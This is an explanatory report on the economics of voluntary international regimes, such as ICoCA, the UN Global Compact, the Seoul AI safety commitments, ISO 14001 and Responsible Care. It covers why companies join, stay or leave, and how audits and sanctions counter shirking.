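# Why companies join, stay out of or quit voluntary international regimes

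## What does a company decide when it joins a voluntary international regime?

A voluntary international regime is a set of standards, with a public list of participants, that companies may join or ignore without breaking the law. Its sponsor, which may be a government, an international body, an industry group or a charity, writes the standards and keeps the list. Such regimes became common in the 1990s, especially in environmental management. The most widely adopted environmental regime, the management standard ISO 14001, had 250,000 participating facilities in 155 countries by 2010, according to *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013), a review of research on such programmes. Other regimes cover labour conditions, food supply, accounting, private security and, more recently, advanced AI.

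Potoski and Prakash call a regime voluntary if no state mandate obliges a firm to join, even if customers, campaigners or officials press the firm hard. That pressure can leave little real choice. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), which oversees a human rights code for private security companies, tells prospective members on its *Private Security Companies* page that governments require ICoCA status in their bidding processes. A Swiss law on private security requires a public authority that hires a security company to make sure the company complies with the code, and ICoCA attributes some of its recruitment to that rule. Because the duty falls on the buyer, a security company that stays out commits no offence, though it may lose the Swiss government as a customer.

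### Membership bodies and one-time pledges

A company's obligations after joining depend largely on whether the regime is a membership body or a one-time pledge. In a membership body, the company pays fees, files reports and deals with an office that can remove it from the list of members. In a one-time pledge, it signs a text at an announcement, and no secretariat follows up. ICoCA is a membership body. The UN Global Compact, the United Nations' corporate responsibility initiative, is also one in practice, although its *Frequently Asked Questions* page rejects the phrase "formal membership organization" and calls companies participants. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, are a pledge.

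ICoCA is the most demanding of the three. Switzerland launched the process that produced the code in 2010, and the association dates from 2013, according to ICoCA's *About Us* page. It is a non-profit under Swiss law whose members fall into three "pillars": governments, security companies and civil society organisations. Each pillar has four of the twelve board seats, and under ICoCA's *Articles of Association* the board normally needs eight votes to decide, including two from every pillar. A company pays a joining fee and annual dues that rise with its revenue. It also submits a self-assessment every year and accepts remote and on-the-ground monitoring, according to ICoCA's *Factsheet for Private Security Companies* (2020). Full members must also obtain certification, which requires approval from ICoCA and from an outside certifier applying a recognised industry standard. The secretariat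 gathers information on members, can visit their sites and receives complaints. The board can demand corrective action and can suspend or expel members that don't take it. Companies may also withdraw, on terms that the Articles leave to the board and the General Assembly, the yearly meeting of all members.

The UN Global Compact asks companies to build ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and anti-corruption into their operations. The chief executive signs a letter of commitment, and the company makes an annual contribution and publishes a yearly report, the Communication on Progress. The report consists of a signed statement of continued support and either a questionnaire or the company's own sustainability report. Nobody at the UN checks whether the company behaves as it reports; the Compact's *Integrity Measures Policy* states that the initiative has neither the mandate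 nor the resources to monitor performance. The Compact does enforce the reporting deadline. Under its *Communication on Progress 2026 Step-by-Step Submission Guide* (2026), a company that had not reported by 31 July 2026 became "non-communicating" on 1 August, and the Compact will remove it on 1 January 2027 if it still has not reported. A company can leave at any time by sending a written notice with its reasons.

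The Seoul commitments consist of a text and a list of signatories. The UK and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024 with sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China. According to the UK government's summary, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks, and to be open about their approach to safety. The main product of that promise is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Officials added more organisations in February 2025, according to the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories pay no dues and file no annual report with a secretariat, and the commitments contain no procedure for resignation or expulsion. Any checking is left to outsiders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier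 Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, graded the frameworks of twelve developers.

What happens to a company that loses interest and does nothing depends on the regime. The Global Compact will delist it within months. ICoCA's board may terminate its membership if its dues remain unpaid sixty days after a notice. A Seoul signatory stays on the list indefinitely. A company has to renew its place in a membership body every year with money and staff time, but it can stay listed under a pledge without spending either. A long stay on the ICoCA list is therefore some evidence that a company still finds membership worth paying for, while a long stay on the Seoul list is very weak evidence that it still supports the pledge.

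A company may also be able to choose its status within a regime, and so how much it takes on. A security company can join ICoCA as an affiliate, with no vote and, under ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct* (2024), no deadline for certification, though it is still subject to reporting and monitoring. Full members do face a deadline. ICoCA's *Transitional Membership Process* (2020) explains that a 2017 amendment gave uncertified "transitional" members two years, and the October 2020 factsheet gives them three. Anyone counting ICoCA "members" has to decide whether to include affiliates.

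### Six outcomes

Public lists record names, and a name can be present or absent for several reasons. It helps to keep six outcomes apart.

| Outcome | What happens | What the public list shows |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | The company accepts the terms and the sponsor lists it | A new name |
| Never being asked | The sponsor makes no approach and the company does not apply | Nothing |
| Declining | The company considers the terms and refuses | Nothing |
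| Leaving by choice | The company withdraws | A missing name, or a "delisted" entry |
| Being removed | The sponsor strikes the company off | A missing name, or a "delisted" entry |
| Lapse | The company stops keeping its promise and announces no exit | The same name as before |

A company's absence from a regime shows what it thinks of the terms only if it refused to join, and refusals are hard to find. ICoCA and the Global Compact accept applications from any eligible company, so most companies outside them have probably never considered joining. Some are not eligible. The UN Global Compact's *Business application handbook* bars tobacco manufacturers, makers and sellers of landmines and cluster bombs, and companies under UN sanctions. Two governments gathered the signatures for the Seoul commitments, so a developer may be absent because those governments did not approach it.

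Leaving by choice is easy to confuse with being removed, because the UN Global Compact calls both "delisting". The term means that the sponsor takes a company off the public list, either for breaking a rule or at the company's own request. For example, the Global Compact's *Company Information* page for the Global Impact Coalition, a Swiss business association, marks it "Delisted" and gives the reason as "Participant requested withdrawal". The stated reason distinguishes the two kinds of exit, but it can mislead. A company that has decided to quit can let the reporting deadline pass instead of formally withdrawing, and so be recorded as removed for failure to report. Another may resign ahead of a scandal that would have got it expelled. The Global Compact has allowed for such resignations. It generally recommends that companies delisted over admitted or proven wrongdoing wait at least three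 years before reapplying, and it extends this to companies that withdrew because they could not uphold the principles. Companies also come off the list when they merge or when a parent company folds a subsidiary's commitments into its own, but these exits are weak evidence of whether membership was worth having.

A sponsor can also remove a company whose conduct has not changed. The Global Compact adopted its exclusion of tobacco manufacturers in September 2017 and, according to the UN Global Compact's *Non-business application handbook*, delisted the participants that fell under it on 15 October. More generally, Potoski and Prakash warn that a sponsor may tighten its standards after firms have joined and spent money on complying, and that firms that expect this may not join. ICoCA's voting rules offer some protection. An amendment to the code needs the support of two-thirds of the members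 present in each pillar, so a little over a third of the voting companies can block one, but affiliates have no vote.

Membership lists don't show when a company has lapsed. Economists use "shirking" for the similar case of a member that keeps its status without doing what membership requires. Potoski and Prakash name three remedies: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. ICoCA uses all three. The Global Compact relies on disclosure backed by delisting, and the Seoul commitments rely on disclosure alone. Even with disclosure, outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company has lapsed. At the Bletchley Park AI summit of November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report of late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. This could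 have been a broken promise or a slow negotiation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that vague wording in the frameworks that followed Seoul also makes it hard to tell whether developers have kept their commitments.

### Net growth and churn

Sponsors like to report how many members they have and how fast the number is growing. Neither figure shows how many companies left. Suppose a regime starts the year with 100 members, 30 companies join and 20 leave. It ends the year with 110:

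100 + 30 − 20 = 110

Churn is the flow of companies into and out of a regime in a period, and net membership is what remains after the two flows have partly cancelled. Suppose a regime starts the year with 100 companies, gains 30 and loses 20. Its sponsor can truthfully announce growth of 10 percent, as could the sponsor of a regime of the same size that gained ten companies and lost none. But in the first regime a fifth of the original members have left (assuming that no newcomer left within the year), and 30 of the 110 current members have been there for less than twelve months.

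The sum also works backwards. Given two yearly totals and the number of arrivals, anyone can compute the departures, even if the sponsor never publishes them:

departures = members at the start + arrivals − members at the end

This gives a number but no reasons, and it lumps resignations together with removals and mergers.

A count of current members can leave out a large number of former ones, as the UN Global Compact shows. Its business handbook gives a figure of more than 20,000 participating companies, and its *Delisted Participants* page gives 19,165 former participants. The second figure includes charities and other non-business bodies, so the comparison is inexact, but there is roughly one former participant for every company now taking part.

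### What kind of good is a place on the list?

Economists sort goods into four types, based on whether the provider can exclude outsiders and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Potoski and Prakash start from these types in their account of voluntary programmes.

| | Use by one leaves less for others | Use by one leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider can exclude outsiders** | Private good (a loaf of bread) | Club good (a film in a half-empty cinema) |
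| **Provider cannot exclude outsiders** | Common pool resource (an ocean fishery) | Public good (clean air) |

A listing in a voluntary regime is a club good, which means that the regime can exclude outsiders from using it and one member's use doesn't prevent another's. The Global Compact forbids delisted companies to use its name or logo, so outsiders cannot lawfully claim the association. When one security company mentions its ICoCA status in a bid, every other member can still do the same.

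The second property holds only up to a point. Potoski and Prakash argue that new members at first make a regime more valuable to existing members, because more customers and officials recognise the name. The gain shrinks as the list grows, and a regime that every company had joined would do little to identify the better ones. When ICoCA created transitional membership, it undertook to distinguish certified from transitional members clearly and to explain the difference to clients, so that the new category would not dilute the value of certification.

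The theory of club goods, which goes back to a 1965 article by the economist James Buchanan, needs one change to fit these regimes. Members of a golf club pay for a course that they use themselves. Members of a voluntary regime may also pay dues, but most of their cost comes from changing how they operate, and that change largely benefits other people, such as the villagers who live beside a guarded mine. In return, the company gets the listing and whatever better treatment comes with it. The participation condition, in its simplest form, is that this treatment must be worth more to the company than the dues and the changed conduct cost it. A company gains even more if it keeps the listing without changing its conduct, as long as nobody finds out.

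## What does a company gain from membership that it could not get alone?

A company can train its guards in human rights or cut its emissions without joining anything. If the new conduct pays for itself, for example by reducing waste, the company has a reason to adopt it whether or not a regime exists. The case for joining therefore has to rest on a benefit that the company could not get from the same conduct alone. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash argue that this benefit is a shared, recognised name.

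### The argument from club theory

They argue that some customers, investors, neighbours and officials would treat a company better if they knew it behaved well, but they can't see most of what happens inside a plant or at a remote site. The company can tell them, but a badly run company can make the same claim, and a sincere one can change its policy next year. Good conduct then goes unrewarded, so companies have less reason to pay for it.

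A regime makes it easier for outsiders to judge companies if its sponsor checks which ones meet the standard. Outsiders then need to know only what the regime's name stands for, not each company's record. Potoski and Prakash give two reasons why the name can be more useful to a company than its own announcement. A single member can't easily rewrite the regime's rules, so outsiders have more reason to believe a member's promise. Members also share the work of making the name known.

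Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), the article from which club theory grew, uses the example of a swimming pool. Each extra member lowers everyone else's share of the bill but makes the pool more crowded. The best number of members and the best size of pool depend on each other, so a club has to settle both together. In a voluntary regime, the strictness of the standard corresponds to the size of the pool.

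Prakash applied the theory to environmental programmes in 2000. *Voluntary Programs*, edited by Prakash and Potoski (2009), extended it to sweatshops, shipping and "blood diamonds", and attributed the uneven success of such programmes to differences in their standards and enforcement.

The practical value of the name is harder to establish. For *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash interviewed managers at three American plants certified to the environmental management standard ISO 14001. Only one described certification as a signal to consumers. Another doubted that most consumers recognised it, though she thought suppliers did, and the third was disappointed that her parent company used it so little in marketing. The nine environmental regulators they interviewed were more impressed. One called ISO 14001 the "gold standard" among programmes of its kind, but added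 that very few regulators would let a certified plant pass without scrutiny. Twelve interviews are limited evidence, but they suggest that the name matters more to officials and business partners than to the public.

Consumers are a weak source of reward because each shopper has an incentive to let others pay. A shopper who pays extra for a cleaner product bears the whole cost but shares the clean air with everyone. Potoski and Prakash observe that green products do better when the buyer also gets a private benefit, such as lower electricity bills from an efficient appliance.

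Outsiders may penalise companies for staying out without rewarding those that join. Investors might not value a chemical company more highly for joining its industry's safety programme, but still value it less if it stays out after its competitors have joined. Joining then benefits the company by avoiding a loss, which is worth as much as a gain of the same size but may be harder for managers to justify to their colleagues.

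### The participation condition

Reputation is only one of the things that a company weighs. With the others included, joining pays if

R + M + G > C + F + E

The literature discusses all six terms but does not set them out in this form, which is a summary made for this report.

| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R, reputation | Goodwill from people who value the name | A friendly story in the local newspaper when a plant obtains ISO 14001 |
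| M, market access | Sales to buyers who require or prefer members | Ford's requirement that its suppliers obtain ISO 14001 |
| G, government | Better treatment by officials, or escape from a new law | Fewer inspections |
| C, conduct | Cost of changes that the company would not otherwise make | A new system for managing pollution |
| F, fees and reporting | Dues, audits and paperwork | Extra staff to prepare for audits |
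| E, exposure | Legal or political risk that membership creates | An audit that uncovers a violation, which regulators then punish |

Each term counts only the difference between joining and the best the company could do outside. A company that would have installed the pollution system anyway should leave it out of C, and one with a famous brand should leave its existing goodwill out of R. The costs can be large. Potoski and Prakash cite estimates of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility to set up an ISO 14001 system and have it audited, and an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told them that large facilities spent about $1 million on average.

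Consider three companies deciding whether to join the same regime. The figures are invented, in thousands of dollars a year.

| Company | R | M | G | C | F | E | Benefits minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already complies, little known | 40 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 30 | 20 | 150 − 55 = +95 |
| Does not comply, little known | 40 | 100 | 10 | 180 | 30 | 20 | 150 − 230 = −80 |
| Already complies, famous, with loyal customers | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 30 | 20 | 25 − 55 = −30 |

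The first company joins and the other two stay out. The third behaves as well as the first, but it stays out because the regime's name would add little to what customers already believe about it. A company's absence is therefore poor evidence that it behaves badly.

The example also shows which companies a regime can change. With benefits of 150 and F and E together at 50, a little-known company joins if its C is below 100. It carries on as before if C is zero, because joining requires no change, or if C is above 100, because it stays out. Only companies whose C is between zero and 100 join and behave differently. A sponsor can widen that range by persuading a large buyer to insist on membership. If M rose from 100 to 200 for the second company, its benefits would reach 250 against costs of 230, and it would join and reform, assuming it pays C and does not shirk.

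Once a company has joined, it cannot recover the part of C that it spent on equipment, training and the first audit. When it decides whether to stay, it therefore compares the benefits with only the continuing costs, and it may remain in a regime that it would not join today. Leaving can also draw attention that the company would have avoided by never joining.

### How large and how strict should a regime be?

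The value of a name depends on how many companies carry it and what they had to do to earn it. Two economists, van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in a paper also called *Green Clubs*, built a mathematical model of both. Identical companies each make one unit of a product, either in the ordinary way or to a cleaner standard of strictness *s*. Buyers can't see how a company made its product, so the company can charge extra for clean production only if a club certifies it. In slightly simplified notation, each member gains

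v(s) − a·s − k(n)

Here v(s) is the extra price that buyers will pay for goods made to the standard, a·s is the extra cost of making them, and k(n) is each member's share of the cost of running a club with *n* members. In the participation condition, v(s) corresponds to R and M, a·s to C, and k(n) to F. The model leaves out G and E.

As the standard gets stricter, the price buyers will pay rises more and more slowly while production costs rise steadily, so the margin between them first grows and then shrinks. Members earn little from a lax standard, because buyers won't pay much for it, or from a very strict one, because it costs so much to meet.

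As a club grows, the cost per member falls because more companies share fixed costs such as promoting the logo. Past a certain size, it rises again because a large club is harder to monitor and to negotiate in. Buyers may also pay less for a label that every product carries. Economists call this crowding "congestion".

As an invented example, suppose the margin v(s) − a·s is 10 and each member's share of the running costs is 80/n + n/5.

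| Members | Share of running costs | Gain per member | Gain of all members together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 40 |
| 25 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 45 |
| 40 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |

Existing members would prefer a club of 20, the size at which each gains the most. The members' combined gain peaks at 25. But if the club must admit any company that meets the standard, newcomers keep joining until membership reaches 40 and nobody gains from belonging. Each newcomer considers its own costs but ignores the crowding it imposes on the others.

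Congestion makes an open club too large, but free riding tends to make it too small. Buyers pay only for their private satisfaction, so companies earn nothing for the benefit to everyone else. Suppose that, with the standard held fixed, each member's conduct is worth a further 6 to the public. The best number of members for society is then 40, which happens to be the number the open club reaches. The open club is too small if the public benefit per member is above 6 and too large if it is below 6.

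The sponsor's aims determine which of these outcomes a club gets. A government usually has to treat companies equally, so it can't turn applicants away. Unless it can tax or subsidise membership, it controls only the strictness of the standard. Open entry eliminates the members' gains at any standard, so the government picks the one that produces the most public benefit. An environmental group that cares only about the public benefit makes the same choice. An industry association wants the highest profit per member, so it prefers a smaller club with a laxer standard. If competition law forbids it to exclude companies, it has no reason to start a club. Van 't Veld and Kotchen conclude that where the public benefit is small, a government may do better to relax competition law for an industry club than to run its own.

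Real companies differ, so those with low costs can still profit in an open club. But as in the model, the last company to join gains almost nothing and will leave if costs rise slightly. In the example, an extra charge of 0.5 per member would shrink the club from 40 members to about 37. Those exits reduce crowding, which gives the remaining members more reason to stay. In a club of fewer than 20, each exit raises the costs of those who remain, so one departure could lead to a series of others. Expulsion also doesn't hurt members who gain nothing from the club, which weakens the sponsor's main threat against shirking.

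### Evidence from ISO 14001

If membership gives companies something they can't get alone, some of them should adopt conduct they would not otherwise have paid for. In the 2005 study, Potoski and Prakash looked for this effect in the legal records of 3,709 American industrial facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Of these, 151 had obtained ISO 14001 certification by December 2001. Potoski and Prakash measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 during which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance with air pollution rules.

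Facilities choose whether to join. A conscientious manager might both seek certification and keep the plant within the law, and a simple comparison of members with non-members would credit the programme with the manager's work. To address this, Potoski and Prakash first estimated how likely each facility was to join, using its size, emissions, past compliance, inspections, neighbourhood and state policies. They then compared members' and non-members' compliance in 2000 and 2001, adjusting for the estimated likelihood of joining and for each facility's record in 1995 and 1996. They left emissions out of the second step because they assumed that emissions affect a facility's legal record only by influencing whether it joins. They defend this assumption by arguing that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and paperwork, and seldom limit how much a plant may emit.

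After these adjustments, certification reduced the share of time a facility spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which Potoski and Prakash put at about 25 days a year. They found similar results with several other statistical methods.

The averages they report for the two groups are much closer together. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 percent of the time and the rest 12.5 percent, a gap of about four days a year. (Their summary statistics also give 11.4 percent as the average for the whole sample, which doesn't fit those two figures.) Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment, which implies that the facilities that joined would otherwise have had clearly worse records than those that did not. That is possible, but the result then depends heavily on a correct model of who joins.

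In the first step, facilities that had always complied and those that had never complied each had about a 1 percent probability of joining, compared with 1.8 percent for facilities that had been out of compliance about half the time. Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), likewise found that ISO 14001 appealed most to companies with middling records. The participation condition may explain this, because the best performers gain little from the name and the worst would have to spend too much to earn it. The effect on compliance was also somewhat smaller, at 6.5 points, when the 2005 analysis covered only facilities with perfect earlier records.

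None of this shows which benefit attracted the companies. The study didn't measure reputation or sales, so a plant that obtained certification to keep a carmaker's business looks the same in the data as one that wanted the goodwill of regulators. The predicted probability of joining was 1.9 percent for plants with few inspections and 2.6 percent for those with many, and it rose from 1.6 percent in less educated neighbourhoods to 3.0 percent in more educated ones. Companies may therefore have been thinking of officials and local residents. Potoski and Prakash caution that other voluntary programmes, on which they had no data, may explain part of the better compliance. They also do not claim that ISO 14001 would work as well if the law were weaker.

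### Joining to forestall a law

The government term, G, covers two different benefits. A company may join a regime to make a new law less likely, or to get easier treatment under existing law.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) offers a theory of how companies can prevent a law by regulating themselves. Citizens who want a law have to organise and lobby for it, which is expensive. Companies can improve their conduct just enough that the law is no longer worth that expense.

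Suppose that a pollution law would be worth 100 to citizens and that campaigning for it would cost them 40. They would gain 60, so they campaign. Now suppose that companies voluntarily make changes worth 65 to the citizens. A law would add only 35, less than the 40 the campaign would cost, so the citizens don't campaign. They end up with 65 instead of 60, and the companies avoid the stricter law. An earlier version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which such a bargain leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, counting the money saved on politics. But if the companies in this example only persuaded citizens that they had made the changes, the citizens would get neither the law nor the improvement.

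As evidence, Maxwell and colleagues used data on toxic chemical releases. They took rising membership of conservation groups as a sign of a growing threat of regulation, and found that companies responded by cutting releases. This is an indirect measure of the threat. People who join conservation groups may also boycott polluters or complain to the local plant, so some of the reduction could reflect concern for reputation. The finding is also about cutting releases, which is different from joining a regime.

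*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tests the political side of the theory more directly, through experiments with voters, activists and government officials, the three groups that might demand environmental rules. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

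Forestalling a law fits awkwardly into club theory because companies that stay outside the regime also escape the law, so the benefit is not a club good. A company should therefore count only the difference its own membership makes. Suppose a proposed law would cost a company $10 million. If its joining lowers the chance of the law by 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving is $10,000, which may be less than the cost of the paperwork. If its joining lowers the chance by 10 percentage points, the expected saving is $1 million.

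On balance, large companies gain more than they lose by joining, as does any company whose absence would be noticed, especially in an industry with few members, such as advanced AI. Potoski and Prakash report that large firms led the creation of the voluntary programmes in the American chemical and forestry industries because they had the most to lose from a bad collective reputation. Some trade associations deal with free riders by requiring their members to participate in the programme. This restores a benefit that free riders can't get, because a company that refuses the programme also loses the association's other services.

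### Joining for regulatory relief

Easier treatment under existing law is a true club benefit, because officials can reserve it for members. Only a government can formally offer it. *Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash, 2008) found that, despite this advantage, government regimes in the United States recruited less easily than private ones. ISO 14001 had about ten times as many American members as the EPA's main voluntary programme, Performance Track, which had similar requirements and offered more. Among the EPA's own programmes, those with the largest regulatory benefits had the fewest members.

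| EPA programme | What a company had to do to join | What it received | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 (from 1991) | Write a short letter promising to cut at least one of 17 chemicals by any amount | A certificate and publicity | About 1,300 |
| Performance Track (from 2000) | Have a clean record and an independently assessed management system, and complete a 29-page application | Publicity, low priority for routine inspections, some relief from reporting and waste rules | 533 in April 2008 |
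| Project XL (from 1995) | Negotiate an individual agreement with the EPA, state officials and local groups | Waivers from specific rules | About 50 |

Regulatory relief was often worth less than it sounded. The EPA estimated that its main exemptions for Performance Track members would save each facility an average of about $1,350 a year, and members also had to file an 11-page annual report. Project XL offered far more. Intel's agreement spared one plant in Arizona 30 to 50 permit reviews a year and saved millions of dollars. But a study of eleven early projects found that companies spent an average of about $350,000 on each proposal and that agreements took an average of 26 months to complete. Intel's savings were large enough to justify the cost, but most companies had no permit problem of that size.

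To see whether the pattern held more widely, Coglianese and Nash scored 29 EPA programmes on how hard they were to enter and how large their benefits were. All three of the programmes with the strictest entry rules offered high benefits, and none of the six easiest did. Average membership fell as entry became harder. SunWise, which asked schools to teach children about the dangers of sunlight, had about 13,000 members and gave them little beyond teaching materials. Sustainable Futures offered faster approval of new chemicals to companies that completed training and a series of risk assessments, and three businesses had qualified after nearly three years.

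Coglianese and Nash attribute the pattern to the political risk an agency takes when it rewards a company whose conduct it can't fully observe. If the company later causes a disaster, the agency faces hostile hearings and perhaps a smaller budget. A larger favour would cause more embarrassment, so officials demand more proof before they grant it. Critics also press for proof. When the EPA proposed more relief for Performance Track members, about thirty environmental organisations asked it to delay until it could show that the benefits to society justified the relief. The EPA's inspector general found that some members performed below the average for their sector. In terms of the participation condition, raising G also raised C and F, by what most companies judged to be a larger amount. Coglianese and Nash predicted that participation would stay low in all but the most inconsequential government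 programmes.

The numbers support this explanation but do not prove it. Coglianese and Nash did not control for how many organisations could have joined each programme, and there are far more schools than makers of new chemicals. SunWise alone pulls up the average for the easy programmes. The closest to a fair comparison comes from an indoor air quality scheme that offered school districts two levels of award with similar benefits. The easier level had 54 members and the harder one 44, a small difference in the expected direction. Project XL may have stayed small partly because the EPA could not process many agreements, each of which cost its regional offices about $111,000. But the agency also received far fewer applications than it had expected, which suggests that companies were reluctant too.

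Members may also receive informal favours from regulators. The EPA promised no leniency to companies in the 33/50 programme, but a study by Innes and Sam, cited by Potoski and Prakash, found that inspection rates fell by 6.6 percent for participants and rose by 8 percent for other firms. If membership caused that difference, companies gained some regulatory relief by joining a programme that required little more than a letter, and the agency never had to defend that relief in public.

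## When does membership stop being a sign of good conduct?

Most of the benefits of joining depend on outsiders believing that members behave better than other companies. Membership is good evidence of that only if joining is harder or more expensive for a badly behaved company than for a well-behaved one. Economists call such an action a signal. The idea goes back to a 1973 paper by Michael Spence, which argued that employers can treat education as evidence of ability if less able people find it harder to complete.

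The earlier example of the participation condition fits this pattern. Membership brought each of the two little-known companies $150,000 a year, but it cost the one that already complied $55,000 and the other $230,000. Only the compliant company joined, so a buyer could treat membership as a sign of compliance.

But $180,000 of the second company's cost was for reforming its conduct. If nobody checks, it can join without reforming and pay only $50,000. It then gains $100,000 a year, slightly more than the compliant company's $95,000. Where such shirking is easy, a regime tends to attract the companies that most need a better image, a pattern economists call adverse selection.

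### How poor performers can drive out good ones

Suppose buyers would pay a company an extra $100,000 a year if they were sure it behaved well, and nothing extra if they were sure it did not. They can't tell which members behave well, so they pay every member the same premium, in proportion to the share that do. Forty well-behaved companies are members. Each spends $60,000 a year on membership, of which $50,000 goes to good conduct it would otherwise drop and $10,000 to fees and reports. A   poor performer spends only the $10,000.

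| Poor performers in the club | Share of members that behave well | Premium | Gain to a good member | Gain to a poor performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 40 | – |
| 10 | 80% | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| 20 | 67% | 67 | 7 | 57 |
| 30 | 57% | 57 | −3 | 47 |

Once 30 poor performers have joined, a good member loses money by staying. If ten good members leave, only half of the remaining 60 behave well. The premium then drops to 50, and each good member that stays loses 10. More good members leave, until only poor performers remain and buyers pay nothing for the name. This is an exit cascade, in which each departure lowers the value of staying for those who remain.

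The cascade starts only if buyers notice who has joined. Potoski and Prakash point out that reputations are "sticky", so a regime can still be well regarded for a while after its standards have slipped. As long as buyers still pay 100, good members have no reason to leave, and poor performers have a strong incentive to join.

### What audits and expulsion change

Now suppose that an auditor visits every member each year before buyers pay, and that the sponsor expels any shirker the auditor catches. A poor performer that joins spends 10 and collects the premium of 100 only if it escapes detection. Joining still pays unless the chance of being caught is above 90 percent, because an expelled company loses only the 10 it spent. If news of an expulsion would also cost the company 200 in lost business, a chance of just over 30 percent is enough to deter it from joining.

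Expulsion is a stronger threat to a good member that is tempted to shirk, because that member has something to lose. Van 't Veld and Kotchen, whose model of green clubs was described earlier, work out when the threat is enough. If expulsion is permanent and *q* is the yearly chance of being caught, a company stays honest when

*q* × (value of staying a member) ≥ (1 − *q*) × (saving from a year of shirking)

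In the example, shirking saves a good member 50 a year. Suppose a company values a permanent gain at ten times its yearly amount. While the club has only good members, each gains 40 a year, so membership is worth 400 and an 11 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter shirking. After ten poor performers have joined, membership is worth 200 and the chance has to be 20 percent. If the yearly gain falls to 5, the chance has to be 50 percent. An audit that deters shirking in a club of good members can therefore fail once poor performers join, so adverse selection leads to more shirking.

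A sponsor may also hesitate to carry out the threat. Trade associations depend on their members' dues, and competition law limits the penalties they can impose. Fines are of little use if a company can resign instead of paying, so expulsion may be the only real penalty. Van 't Veld and Kotchen note that a sponsor that would lose by expelling members will be tempted to let offenders off, and that it can make its threat more credible by handing enforcement to an outside auditor.

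### The three checks and the size of the roster

Potoski and Prakash name three remedies for shirking: outside audits, which find shirkers; public disclosure, which lets buyers and campaigners respond to them; and sanctions, which take away their status. Each is weak without the others. For example, in 1994 the American chemical industry's association began offering members a review by a visiting team, but according to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, the company under review owned the report and decided who could see it. A poor result might embarrass the managers, but customers would not learn of it.

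Checks cost money, and strict rules put companies off. Suppose a strict programme attracts 50 companies that each cut pollution by 20 tonnes, and a looser one attracts 400 that each cut it by 4 tonnes. The strict programme cuts 1,000 tonnes and the looser one 1,600, although membership of the strict one is much better evidence of good conduct. A sponsor that cares about total pollution might choose the looser rules. Another option is to offer several grades, as the LEED programme for green buildings does with its certified, silver, gold and platinum levels. Companies can then join at the level they can afford, and outsiders can still tell them apart.

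The right check also depends on why members fall short. Some shirk to save money. Others, especially small suppliers that joined because a customer insisted, may lack the staff or knowledge to comply. Expelling them would remove companies that training might have improved.

### Responsible Care

The best-known test of these ideas concerns Responsible Care, a programme adopted in October 1989 by the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American chemical trade body. The association required all its members to take part. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled none of them for falling short.

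In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They added up each facility's reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by how dangerous each chemical was, and compared the total with the amount expected for a facility of that size and type. The programme had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

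Members in 1990 were larger, better known and more specialised in chemicals than other companies. They also polluted more than similar companies, as adverse selection predicts. But most had presumably joined the association for its lobbying, before Responsible Care existed. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 knew about the programme when they applied, so they provide a better test of adverse selection. They too polluted more than the companies that stayed out, although the estimated link between pollution and joining was only about half as strong.

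The evidence on exits does not fit the cascade. If poor performers were driving out good ones, the companies that left should have been cleaner than those that stayed. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving to avoid being "tarred by the same brush", or that dirty ones were rushing to join. Leavers, like members in general, were dirtier than companies outside the programme, though the study did not compare leavers directly with the members that stayed. Some later exits may have come from pressure to improve. In 1996 the association began giving a board committee the names of lagging members, and Nash reports that some companies resigned after board members and staff urged them to do more.

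King and Lenox also tested whether members shirked. After 1989, non-members sped up their yearly reductions in toxic releases by about 11 percentage points, while members sped up theirs by only about 2. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar companies, but this second result was no longer statistically significant when the analysis compared each company only with its own past record. That method could use only the few companies that joined or left. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress than that it slowed it. They suggest that non-members may have sped up more because the programme focused outside attention on them.

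Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more fully than outsiders did. The study measured only emissions. Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized members. Some had done little more than write down their existing practices, while others had reorganised how they worked. Nearly all had increased their contact with local residents and their checks on distributors, which emissions data would not show.

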